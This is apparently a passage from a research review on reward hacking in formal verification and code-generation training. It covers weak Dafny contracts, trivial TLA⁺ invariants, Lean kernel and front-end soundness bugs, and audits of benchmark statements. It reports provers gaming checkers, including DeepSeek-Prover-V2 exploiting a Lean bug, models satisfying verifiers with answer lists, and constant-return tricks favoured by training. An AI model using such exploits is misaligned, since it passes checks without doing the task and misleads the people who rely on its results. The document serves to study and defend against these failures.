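The hack rate counts programs that replace a postcondition with `ensures true` or insert `assume false`, from which Dafny can prove anything. A program that just returns 0 counts as a strict success if it verifies against the original contract. A model could therefore exploit a weak contract in every exercise and still have a hack rate of zero. A low hack rate is evidence against tampering, but it doesn't show whether the contracts were strong enough.

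### What happened after filtering

To remove the bad contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the exercise, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. It kept only 196 of the 677 tasks (29%) from APPS, which had supplied the first experiment, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. The first experiment had apparently used some of the benchmark's least suitable tasks.

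In a new run on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward started at 0.003, rose to 0.247 after 120 steps and fell to 0.097 after 150. The reward on the training tasks also fell over those last 30 steps, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap between 0.539 and 0.097 came from exploitation, because other things changed too. The filter also removed easy tasks, on which a model would have done well without exploiting the specification. The new tasks came from a wider range of sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. The logged answers can't establish a rate of exploitation either, since they cover only five prompts, about 2% of the validation set. Answers became shorter and more alike during training, which is consistent with the model settling on a few templates, but the same might happen if it were learning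 to write concise, correct programs.

A model with 30 billion parameters made legitimate progress on the filtered tasks. Trained with Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts per task, it eventually verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% before training. Almost all of its successes came on the first attempt. After a failed attempt, it often submitted an empty or nearly empty program instead of repairing the proof.

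### Models without special training

Bursuc and colleagues ran nine general-purpose models on the benchmark without training them for it. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages between them. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies programs in the Rust language) and 27% in Lean.

The researchers then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. So roughly a quarter of these verified programs met a specification that differed from the original intention. This figure is rough because the sample was small and gave a source with 62 tasks as much weight as one with hundreds. It is also an upper limit on the share of programs that behave in unintended ways, since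 a program can do the right thing even when its specification doesn't require it.

Some of the bad translations were extreme. One Dafny task used functions for splitting text into lines and words without defining them. The language model that translated the task into Verus wrote functions that always return the word "dummy", and replaced a detailed input-validity check with one that accepts every input.

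Bursuc and colleagues describe a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks as having weaker specifications that allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5, the strongest of the nine models in Lean, solved 38.0% of this set and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 6.1% of the weaker set and 10.7% of the others. Weak specifications may therefore have helped the strongest prover most. But the two sets differ in other ways, and the researchers did not count the trivial solutions or run the unit tests that came with the weaker set.

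They also added prose descriptions to the tasks from one source, VERINA, and found no significant improvement in the success rate. This is unsurprising, because the verifier checks only the contract. The descriptions might still have led the models to write more of the programs people wanted, but the success rate doesn't measure that.

### Contracts that the right program fails

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* tests a strong prover that can't choose the program. For each of VERINA's 189 tasks, the company gave Aristotle a contract and a finished program and asked whether the program meets the contract. Aristotle proved that 160 of the programs meet their contracts and 23 do not, and left six unresolved.

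One of the 23 programs returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. The numbers 4 and 1 each appear twice, and the contract requires tied numbers to come in order of first appearance, but the program doesn't return them in that order. Harmonic describes this in one place as a bug in the algorithm and in another as an incorrectly stated postcondition. Both descriptions are possible because a disproof shows that a program doesn't meet its contract, but not which of the two is wrong.

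The 23 disproofs, about 12% of the benchmark, are a clear benefit of stronger search. A weaker prover would have failed to find a proof without settling whether one existed. The 160 proofs are less informative about the contracts, because a correct program also satisfies a contract that requires almost nothing.

### When the model writes the condition itself

Weak conditions are an even greater risk when the model writes them. TLA⁺ is a language for describing systems such as databases that run on many machines. An engineer describes how the system moves from one state to the next and writes an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state. A program called TLC then checks the invariant in every state a small version of the system can reach. A model that writes the whole description can pass by declaring `TypeOK == TRUE`, which holds in any system.

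*TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) added a test that catches trivial invariants such as `TRUE`. After TLC accepts a description, the software slightly alters the invariant and runs TLC again. The description passes only if TLC now finds a violation. For example, if a counter takes values from 0 to N, the invariant "the count is between 0 and N" becomes false when the 0 is changed to 1, and TLC finds the violation. No such alteration makes `TRUE` false, so a description with that invariant fails the test. In training, passing this final test earned twice as much reward as passing TLC.

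The trained 20-billion-parameter model passed TLC on 9 of 30 held-out problems, and all nine invariants also passed the alteration test. Another version, trained on pairs of better and worse outputs, passed TLC on seven, but one of those had an invariant that was always true. Spencer and colleagues say that a model trained only to pass TLC would readily learn to write such invariants. They report no such run, though, and every example in their initial training set had already passed the alteration test. The results show that a model can learn with the alteration test as a safeguard, but not how much exploitation the test prevented.

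Most of the successful outputs follow one template, in which the invariant only restricts which values each variable may take. For a lock that several processes share, such an invariant might require each process to be waiting, holding the lock or idle. It would pass the alteration test without ruling out two processes holding the lock at once. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not catch nontrivial invariants that leave out the system's important properties.

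*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer-grained reward for a similar problem in Dafny, where the model receives a finished program and has to write its contract. The method runs the program on sample inputs and changes the outputs to wrong ones, which a good contract should reject. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the tests pair the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list, for which the program returns −1, with 99.

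A contract that requires only that the answer be at least as large as every number in a nonempty list rejects one of the four wrong outputs (the answer 3). A contract that also requires the answer to come from the list rejects three. Each contract can score up to 0.5 for verification and the steps before it, and up to another 0.5 for the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects, so these two score 0.625 and 0.875. An empty contract, `ensures true`, would score 0.5 under these rules, more than a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify (0.2), so Huang and colleagues give it zero.

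They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward missing. With the full reward, its contracts rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs, up from 17.8% before this training. Without the reward for rejections, they rejected 19.1%. Rewarding verification alone therefore left the contracts no less precise than before training, perhaps because the penalty for empty contracts still applied. When the researchers instead removed the reward for verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the verifier could prove that the program met its contract less often than before training.

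This method compares the contract with the program rather than with what the program was meant to do, so a contract that describes buggy behaviour can earn the full reward.

### How training differs from extra sampling

Training changes the small model's chances of producing an intended candidate (c) and an unintended one (u), while drawing more samples does not. If training multiplied c and u by the same factor on each task, that task's unintended share would stay the same. But a model applies what it learns on one task to others, so a trick that works on many tasks becomes more likely on all of them.

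Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 90% of the time and returns a constant the other 10%. Honest attempts pass 10% of the time and are correct when they pass. Constants pass only on the 30% of tasks that have weak contracts. Returning a constant therefore earns three times as much reward on average, so training favours it. The table shows how the results of single attempts change if training raises the frequency of constants from 10% to 90% without improving the honest attempts. All figures are invented.

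| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 12% | 28% |
| Attempts that are correct | 9% | 1% |
| Unintended share of passes | 25% | 96% |

Extra sampling would have had the opposite effect. If the untrained model kept trying until something passed, the unintended share would fall from 25% to about 16%, because every task with a strong contract would eventually get a correct program. The effect of training also depends on how common weak contracts are. If fewer than 10% were weak, honest attempts would receive more reward on average and training would favour them.

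Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for an idealized form of training in which the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The unintended share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

q is the current unintended share. The vectors s_G, s_H and s_N are the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of q. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so exploitation can reinforce itself once it becomes common.

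Moya and colleagues also prove that the verifier's own records can't show whether it is accepting wrong answers. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one case and some wrong ones in another, but the model would receive the same rewards in both, so the training logs would look the same. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as a person's judgment of some accepted answers. In the paper's language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such judgments reversed the trend.

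There is some evidence that models learn general tricks in this way. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required finding a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each train instead, which satisfied the verifier. Models without such training, including GPT-4.5, did not, though the two groups also differ in many other ways. The most general trick is to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that doing so increases reward under almost any reward function, and cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased over a training run of OpenAI's o3. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make such reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

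Weak tests do not always contain a shortcut that a model can learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained small models for 400 steps on 250 tasks with MBPP's original tests. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the MBPP+ tests, and about 48% of these were actually wrong. The proportion of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same errors. On held-out tasks, the model did only 0.2 percentage points worse than one trained on the MBPP+ tests. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no shared shortcut to reinforce, whereas in Dafny it could reinforce returning 0. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find patterns in the weak tests that these did not.

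## Do stronger systems also break the checker?

During training, a model can learn a trick, such as returning 0, and use it on every task with a weak contract. If the checker has a bug, the model could learn to exploit it on every task, whatever the specification requires.

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. The faulty sorting contract let through bad sorting programs but didn't affect other contracts. A soundness bug in the checker, however, usually lets someone prove a contradiction, and from that any statement in mathematics.

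Exploits of such a bug make up a larger share of accepted proofs when the problem is harder. Suppose a trick that exploits the bug succeeds in one attempt in 10,000, whatever the theorem. If a prover finds a valid proof in one attempt in ten, about 0.1% of the accepted proofs rely on the trick. That share rises to about 99% if the prover finds a valid proof in one attempt in a million, and to 100% if the theorem is false.

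### What a Lean user has to trust

The kernel checks finished proofs, but most users see its result through Lean's front end. The front end, which is much larger than the kernel, translates what people type into the kernel's language, runs commands that search for proofs, and displays warnings. A bug in the front end can't corrupt the kernel's logic, but it can make Lean report success when the proof is incomplete.

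Users also have to trust the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but a file can declare others. If a file declares the theorem it is supposed to prove as an axiom, Lean accepts the theorem. The placeholder `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step, relies on an axiom that can be used to prove any statement.

Some proofs include a long calculation that would be slow in the kernel. Lean can run it as compiled code instead and record the result as an extra axiom. The user then also has to trust the compiler and every fast routine that the library substitutes for a slower definition.

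### A prover that used a front-end bug

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model trained to write Lean proofs. In 2025, at least three of its claimed proofs turned out to depend on a bug in Lean's front end. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, a command that searches the library for useful theorems could leave a step unfinished without triggering the usual warning, so Lean reported success. One proof was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems. The other two were for PutnamBench and came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Lean versions from 4.20.0 onwards do not have the bug.

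Vamshi and Yang (2026) came across the same trick while comparing proof-search methods in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They tested three provers in Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug, and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Only the smaller DeepSeek model produced accepted proofs that depended on `sorry`, and only on PutnamBench. The table shows its results on 659 problems. "Sampling" means independent attempts, while the tree search concentrates on proof plans that seem promising, judged partly by whether earlier attempts at them compiled.

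| Search | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Invalid | Valid | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

Quadrupling the number of samples added one valid solution and four invalid ones. With the tree search, the same increase added nine valid and eight invalid solutions, and the invalid share hardly changed. The tree search counted any attempt that compiled as a success, so it may have steered the model towards the trick. Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the counts to the search method, and the shares are imprecise because the numbers are small and each setting was run only once. But the number of invalid proofs grew with more search in both cases.

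The other two provers had also learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs, but neither produced any proofs of this kind. The trick also failed for the DeepSeek model on one physics benchmark, where signs of it appeared in attempts at only one of 200 problems and none of those attempts compiled. More search therefore yielded more of these proofs from a model that already used the trick, but there is no sign that it led the other models to start using it.

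Training may have strengthened the habit, since an invalid proof that Lean reports as successful can earn the same reward as a valid one. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because neither paper tracked the trick during the DeepSeek model's training.

### Looking for bugs on purpose

In most of the 2026 cases, people were using AI to look for bugs. Early in the year, a researcher working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant. The same search found no bugs that severe in Lean's official kernel.

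According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel in the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug added little risk.

The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The kernel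 did not check certain parts of a data type's definition that the rest of the definition never used. Lean's front end does check them, so an exploit had to bypass it and send the definition directly to the kernel.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found other mistakes, which took six fixes. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, four of the six fixed actual or possible soundness bugs. Later in August, Selsam used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction. One required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, enough to overflow a counter that Lean uses to track objects. All three needed deliberately constructed input, not ordinary source code, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0.

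Bugs like these are hard to find by ordinary testing. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes an independent version of the kernel, explains that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never anticipated a problem. An AI system that can read the whole kernel and try strange inputs is well suited to finding them.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different result from its logical definition when given an extremely large position. A piece of text was empty under one method of evaluation but not under the other, which is a contradiction. The company found the discrepancy while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on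 compiled code and the extra axiom that comes with it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the discrepancy within five days.

These searches show that capable models can find bugs when people ask them to, but not how often a prover will exploit a bug when asked for a proof. The DeepSeek case is much better evidence on that question, because the model was supposed to be proving theorems. The Collatz disproof probably belongs with the deliberate searches, since it bypassed the front end and fitted the kernel's bug so closely. If the model had only been asked to settle the conjecture and had exploited the kernel on its own, the case would be much stronger evidence that capable provers attack their checkers.

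The deliberate searches still matter for training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a trick the model has tried, and random attempts would almost never produce an input as contrived as the ones these searches found. But a model that can analyse the kernel could produce one on purpose, as in adversarial Goodhart.

### Statement files, axiom lists and extra kernels

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that the Lean developers built for AI mathematics competitions.

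Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool that checks a prover's submission against a theorem statement the user has written in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the result, and checks that the submitted theorem and every definition its statement uses match the trusted file. This prevents a submission from quietly redefining a symbol to make the theorem easy. The tool then rejects any axiom the user has not permitted and runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

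The list of axioms is enough to expose both the DeepSeek trick, which depends on `sorry`, and the Trail of Bits proof, which depends on the compiler. Comparator also blocks Hulin's exploit because the untrusted program no longer shares a process with the kernel. Comparator alone could not stop the Collatz disproof, because Comparator's final step used the same faulty kernel.

Independent kernels are meant to cover that gap. The main one in July was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Nanoda did not have the bug that the Collatz disproof exploited in the official kernel, but the week-old version that checked the disproof accepted it because that version had an unrelated bug.

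A second checker helps catch accidental errors. If each of two checkers misses one invalid proof in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one in a million. But a proof designed to fool both can exploit an unrelated bug in each. The official kernel never checked one expression in the Collatz disproof, so that expression could be anything, including something that the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept. The nanoda bug was already public, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

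In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after the bug report, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Selsam's searches soon produced such cases. De Moura reports that nanoda, an independent kernel, caught all the mistakes from the first search. It also rejected two of the three later bogus proofs but accepted the third. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, another independent kernel, lean4lean, probably did not have the bug that let the third proof through. Lean4lean did have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because its code for data types was adapted from the official kernel. Extra kernels are therefore useful, but they can share bugs with the official one.

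### What Lean's developers advise now

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) currently recommends running `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with all four. The command also runs the official kernel with stricter memory handling, so that memory corruption stops the check instead of silently producing a wrong answer.

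One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a consistency proof, which shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory. It therefore can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's logic, the kind that allowed the Collatz disproof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, but this would matter only if the proof also happened to depend on a bug in the official kernel.

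The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still be faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. An attacker might still combine different bugs in the two compilers, but would have far fewer bugs to choose from than in two unverified kernels.

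Extra kernels don't catch misformalized statements. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture past six kernel checks.

### Does a shared checker become safer?

Developers need to fix a checker bug only once, whereas each flawed contract needs its own repair. After fixing the Collatz bug, Lean's developers added the exploit to a shared set of tests so that other kernels could benefit. The kernel is also small and stable enough to justify the effort of a consistency proof, but few one-off specifications are. Stronger AI helped find the bugs and then helped build a kernel that rules out many of them.

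The number of bugs found in 2026 doesn't show how many remain, since people were searching much harder than before. The official kernel is also still changing, and each change could introduce a mistake. But the developers can compare it with the verified kernels, and Breitner is updating con-leche's proof alongside the changes. Over time, the checker will probably become much harder to exploit, even for stronger provers.

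But users benefit only if they run the improved checks. Vamshi and Yang's provers could still use the DeepSeek trick because the experiment ran on an old version of Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on them.

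Size is another obstacle. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest developments.

Speed matters even more in training, where a model may submit hundreds of thousands of attempts, so fast checkers make compromises. Axiom's *verify proof*, for example, trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly, according to its documentation, which recommends slower alternatives for untrusted code. If a fast check supplies the reward and a strict one runs only at the end, the strict check can reject invalid proofs but can't undo what the model has learned. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the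 strictest available verification to compute the reward.

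## How cheaply do review and automated checks catch unintended solutions?

Even a flawless checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person or another program has to detect that the statement is wrong. If this takes little effort, the extra loopholes a stronger search finds matter much less.

There are good reasons to think that catching unintended solutions takes little effort. A specification is usually much shorter than whatever satisfies it. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a Lean library of about 30,000 lines on the theory of machine learning, and one of its main results, Dudley's theorem, takes about 20 short lines to state. People are also suspicious of easy successes. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, present a benchmark of research problems in Lean. If a model appears to solve one of the open problems, they consider a mistake in the statement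 more likely than new mathematics, and they review the statement before claiming anything. Finally, once someone has closed a gap in a specification, no later system can exploit it, however strong.

All three reasons have limits. Dudley's theorem is short because it relies on definitions elsewhere in the library. One defines the entropy of a set as the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover it. If no finite number is enough, the library sets the entropy to 0, where a mathematician would expect infinity. This doesn't affect Dudley's theorem, which separately requires a set that finitely many balls can cover. But a reviewer has to read the definition to know that the extra condition matters, so checking 20 lines can require reading many more.

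Repairs don't reach every copy of a specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited seven versions of miniF2F, a set of competition problems. They found 13 provable faults in an early copy of one version and 6 in its current copy, but papers often don't say which version they used. *Formal Conjectures* leaves known errors in its frozen snapshots so that results stay comparable, and corrects them only in the next release.

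### Vacuity checks and mutation tests

Hardware engineers automated part of this review decades ago. A model checker explores every state a design can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. Suppose the property is that every request eventually gets a grant. If a mistake prevents the design from ever issuing a request, the property holds whether or not the design can issue grants. A vacuity detector replaces "gets a grant" with something impossible and runs the check again. If the altered property still passes, the original passed vacuously.

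Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who developed this technique in the 1990s, reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the design's surroundings. Finding these problems took only a few extra runs of a tool.

However, vacuity detection finds only conditions that have no effect. It would not have flagged the sorting contract that permits the empty list, because both parts of that contract rule out some wrong answers. The first excludes unsorted lists, and the second excludes lists containing numbers that were not in the input.

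Mutation testing can find such gaps. The tester starts with a correct program, makes small changes that should break it, and checks whether the specification rejects each altered version. For example, a sorting function altered to drop the last number from its answer would still meet the faulty contract, which would expose the gap. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar by hand when they disabled duplicate detection in IronFleet and found that the server still verified.

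Mutation testing needs a correct program to start from, which may not exist yet if the aim is to have an AI system write one. It can only reveal gaps that its changes to the program happen to expose. Someone also has to interpret the results, since a specification may correctly accept an altered program, such as one that breaks a tie differently when either choice is allowed.

### An audit of 10,000 Lean statements

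Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 automatic checks for Lean and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements counting duplicates. Most of the checks search for places where Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics. For example, Lean's natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so when the check finds a − b, it uses Lean to try to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is at most a. It issues a warning only if that attempt fails. Other checks do the same for division by zero and logarithms of non-positive numbers.

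Three checks look for more serious faults. One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to look for a counterexample. Another tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict one another. The third searches for axioms and unfinished proofs that a prover could cite.

The audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate. Half of the certified findings (199) are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, so their 74 findings count twice.

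The uncertified findings are only warnings. The researchers examined 55 of them by hand and judged 42 to be real problems and 13 false alarms. A language model can do some of this sorting cheaply. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified about 83% of the warnings correctly for nine cents in total. GPT-5.2 did about as well for 18 cents, and it removed 35% of the warnings in a larger run on ProverBench. The paper reports that this run kept every confirmed problem. That is hard to reconcile with the hand-labelled sample, because those 55 warnings also came from ProverBench and GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed 7 of the 42 real problems among them.

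These checks can't establish whether a statement means the same as the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried language models for this task, giving them 92 problems with known labels and asking about six kinds of error in each, for a total of 552 judgments.

| Model | Real errors found | Alarms that were real | Cost for 92 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 87% | 30% | $13.71 |
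| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 91% | 24% | $6.86 |
| Gemini Flash, no extended reasoning | 80% | 28% | $0.48 |

Even the most expensive model cost about 15 cents per problem. The greater burden is the human time spent dealing with false alarms, which the paper doesn't report. At least two of every three alarms were false, even though the problems came from sources with known errors. The reported rates imply that roughly one judgment in seven involved a real error. If only one in fifty did, as might happen in a carefully written collection, about 95% of Claude's alarms would be false. The models were much better at detecting wrong definitions than mistranslated claims. They date from around the end of 2025, so newer models may do better.

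These faults can raise or lower prover scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had certified faults and could not be proved as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. By contrast, repairing ProofNet statements that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores.

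A prover can return an unintended solution only through the second kind of fault, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Counts of faulty statements can therefore overstate the number of loopholes, and a counterexample search mostly finds false statements, which nobody could have exploited.

### Using provers to find bad statements

*Formal Conjectures* uses strong search to audit its statements, by regularly having AlphaProof try to prove and disprove them. A surprisingly easy proof may mean that the statement is too weak. A disproof of a special case that mathematicians know to be true means that a definition is wrong.

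One of the errors that AlphaProof helped to uncover was in a problem about infinite graphs. Erdős and András Hajnal had asked whether such a graph could need a very large infinite number of colours even though every part of a certain smaller, still uncountable, size needs at most countably many. A later paper by Erdős left out "at most", so every such part had to need exactly a countable infinity of colours. This version has a trivial solution, which AlphaProof found. If countably many colours are enough for an uncountable part, uncountably many of its vertices must share a colour. No edges connect those vertices, so they form a part of the same size that needs only one colour, which breaks the condition.

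AlphaProof is one of several safeguards. Reviewers with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution, and they increasingly use language models to compare the Lean with its source. New definitions should also come with test lemmas, simple facts that should hold if the definition is right. For example, a test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the definition of odd polynomials that no polynomial could satisfy. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection's 7,559 statements, so this safeguard takes a lot of writing.

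By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations.

| Type of error | What went wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The Lean dropped a condition or changed the logic | 140 (48%) |
| Semantic | The author overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 (35%) |
| Implicit convention | The source left out something experts would assume | 23 (8%) |
| Reporting | The problem changed as later texts repeated it | 15 (5%) |
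| Syntactic | Lean read an expression differently, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Mathematical | The source itself contained a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

About 87% of these errors arose in the translation to Lean, so a reviewer could in principle find them by comparing the Lean version with its source. The rest are harder to find because the source itself is incomplete or wrong.

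Many errors still got through. The audit that found three weakened statements in a set of 100 found at least 14 unfaithful statements in total. Four could not be proved as written, and another seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals. Those seven are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that bad statements look suspicious, because their proofs would not be unusually short or easy.

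AlphaProof didn't expose the four unprovable statements either. It ran through the set 20 times, ten at each of two search budgets, and disproved nothing. Each attempt at the larger budget took about 0.8 hours on one of Google's AI chips. At that rate, one pass through the current collection would take about 6,000 chip-hours, which a large AI company could easily supply but a volunteer project probably couldn't.

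### AI reviewers with different jobs

*OpenFrontiers* relies on AI for its reviews. Its benchmark has 200 research problems, 110 solved in 2026 and 90 still open. For each one, software first confirms that the Lean statement compiles and that Lean's standard automation can neither prove nor refute it. One AI reviewer then compares the statement with its original source, and another looks for ways Lean's rules could make it mean something else. If they object, the statement goes through up to two rounds of repairs.

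At the end, both reviewers approved 139 statements without comment. One had minor objections to another 38, and both had minor objections to the remaining 23. Neither found a fault serious enough to require another fix. Giving the reviewers different jobs is sensible because a statement can look like a faithful translation but misuse Lean's conventions, or be flawless Lean but express the wrong problem. But these counts only measure how often the reviewers objected, and both could have missed the same fault.

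In the Lean library described in *AI4SLT*, the developers planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them. Three of the statements Claude was trying to prove were false, and several rounds of review by the AI did not catch them. One assumed that a rectangle would cover the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve goes up and down. The paper introduces these cases as successful proofs of false statements, but it also says that Claude kept reporting the proofs as unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites. Eventually a person constructed counterexamples that showed the statements were wrong.

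Repeated failure to prove a statement gave the developers a reason to recheck it. If a statement had been true but weaker than they intended, Claude could have proved it, and they would have had no such warning. The developers now recommend that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. They estimate that the whole project took about 500 hours of supervised work, but don't say how much of that was review.

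*Formal Conjectures*, too, reports neither the hours human reviewers spend nor the share of errors they miss. The clearest sign that review can take a lot of work is still the Aletheia team's decision not to use Lean because of the effort of checking translations.

### Can software pick out the correct patches?

Program repair has better data, because researchers have spent years building tools to predict which plausible patches are wrong. Some detectors look for suspicious code patterns, some run extra tests, and some learn from patches that people have labelled. Earlier studies often tested them on collections with an unrealistic mix of correct and wrong patches. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on two sets of patches that repair tools produce in normal use. One set came from ten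 traditional tools and the other from RepairLLaMA, which uses a language model.

The table shows results for two detectors with opposite strengths. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to judge each patch, and Invalidator runs extra tests.

| Patches from | Detector | Wrong share of the patches it keeps | Correct patches it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tools | None | 84% | 0% |
| Traditional tools | LLM4PatchCorrect | 60% | 55% |
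| Traditional tools | Invalidator | 79% | 8% |
| RepairLLaMA | None | 63% | 0% |
| RepairLLaMA | LLM4PatchCorrect | 51% | 63% |
| RepairLLaMA | Invalidator | 62% | 11% |

LLM4PatchCorrect removed most of the wrong patches but also more than half of the correct ones. Invalidator kept nearly all the correct patches but hardly reduced the share that were wrong. Both detectors helped less with patches from RepairLLaMA. On those patches, none of the detectors did significantly better than random guessing on a measure that accounts for every kind of mistake. One possible reason is that code from a language model looks more natural, whether or not it is correct, and at least one detector relies on unnatural code as a sign that a patch is wrong.

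Williams and colleagues also considered a developer who ignores the detectors and reads the patches in random order. If K of the N patches are correct, the chance of seeing at least one correct patch among the first n is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five patches, two of them correct, a developer who reads three has a 90% chance of seeing a correct one. This simple strategy outperformed the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector.

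This result partly supports the view that review takes little effort. The lists of patches are usually short: an earlier experiment found a median of two different patches per tool for each bug, and a developer could expect to find a correct patch, if there was one, after reading about two. Surveyed developers also seem willing to do some of this work, and roughly a fifth were prepared to review up to ten patches for a bug.

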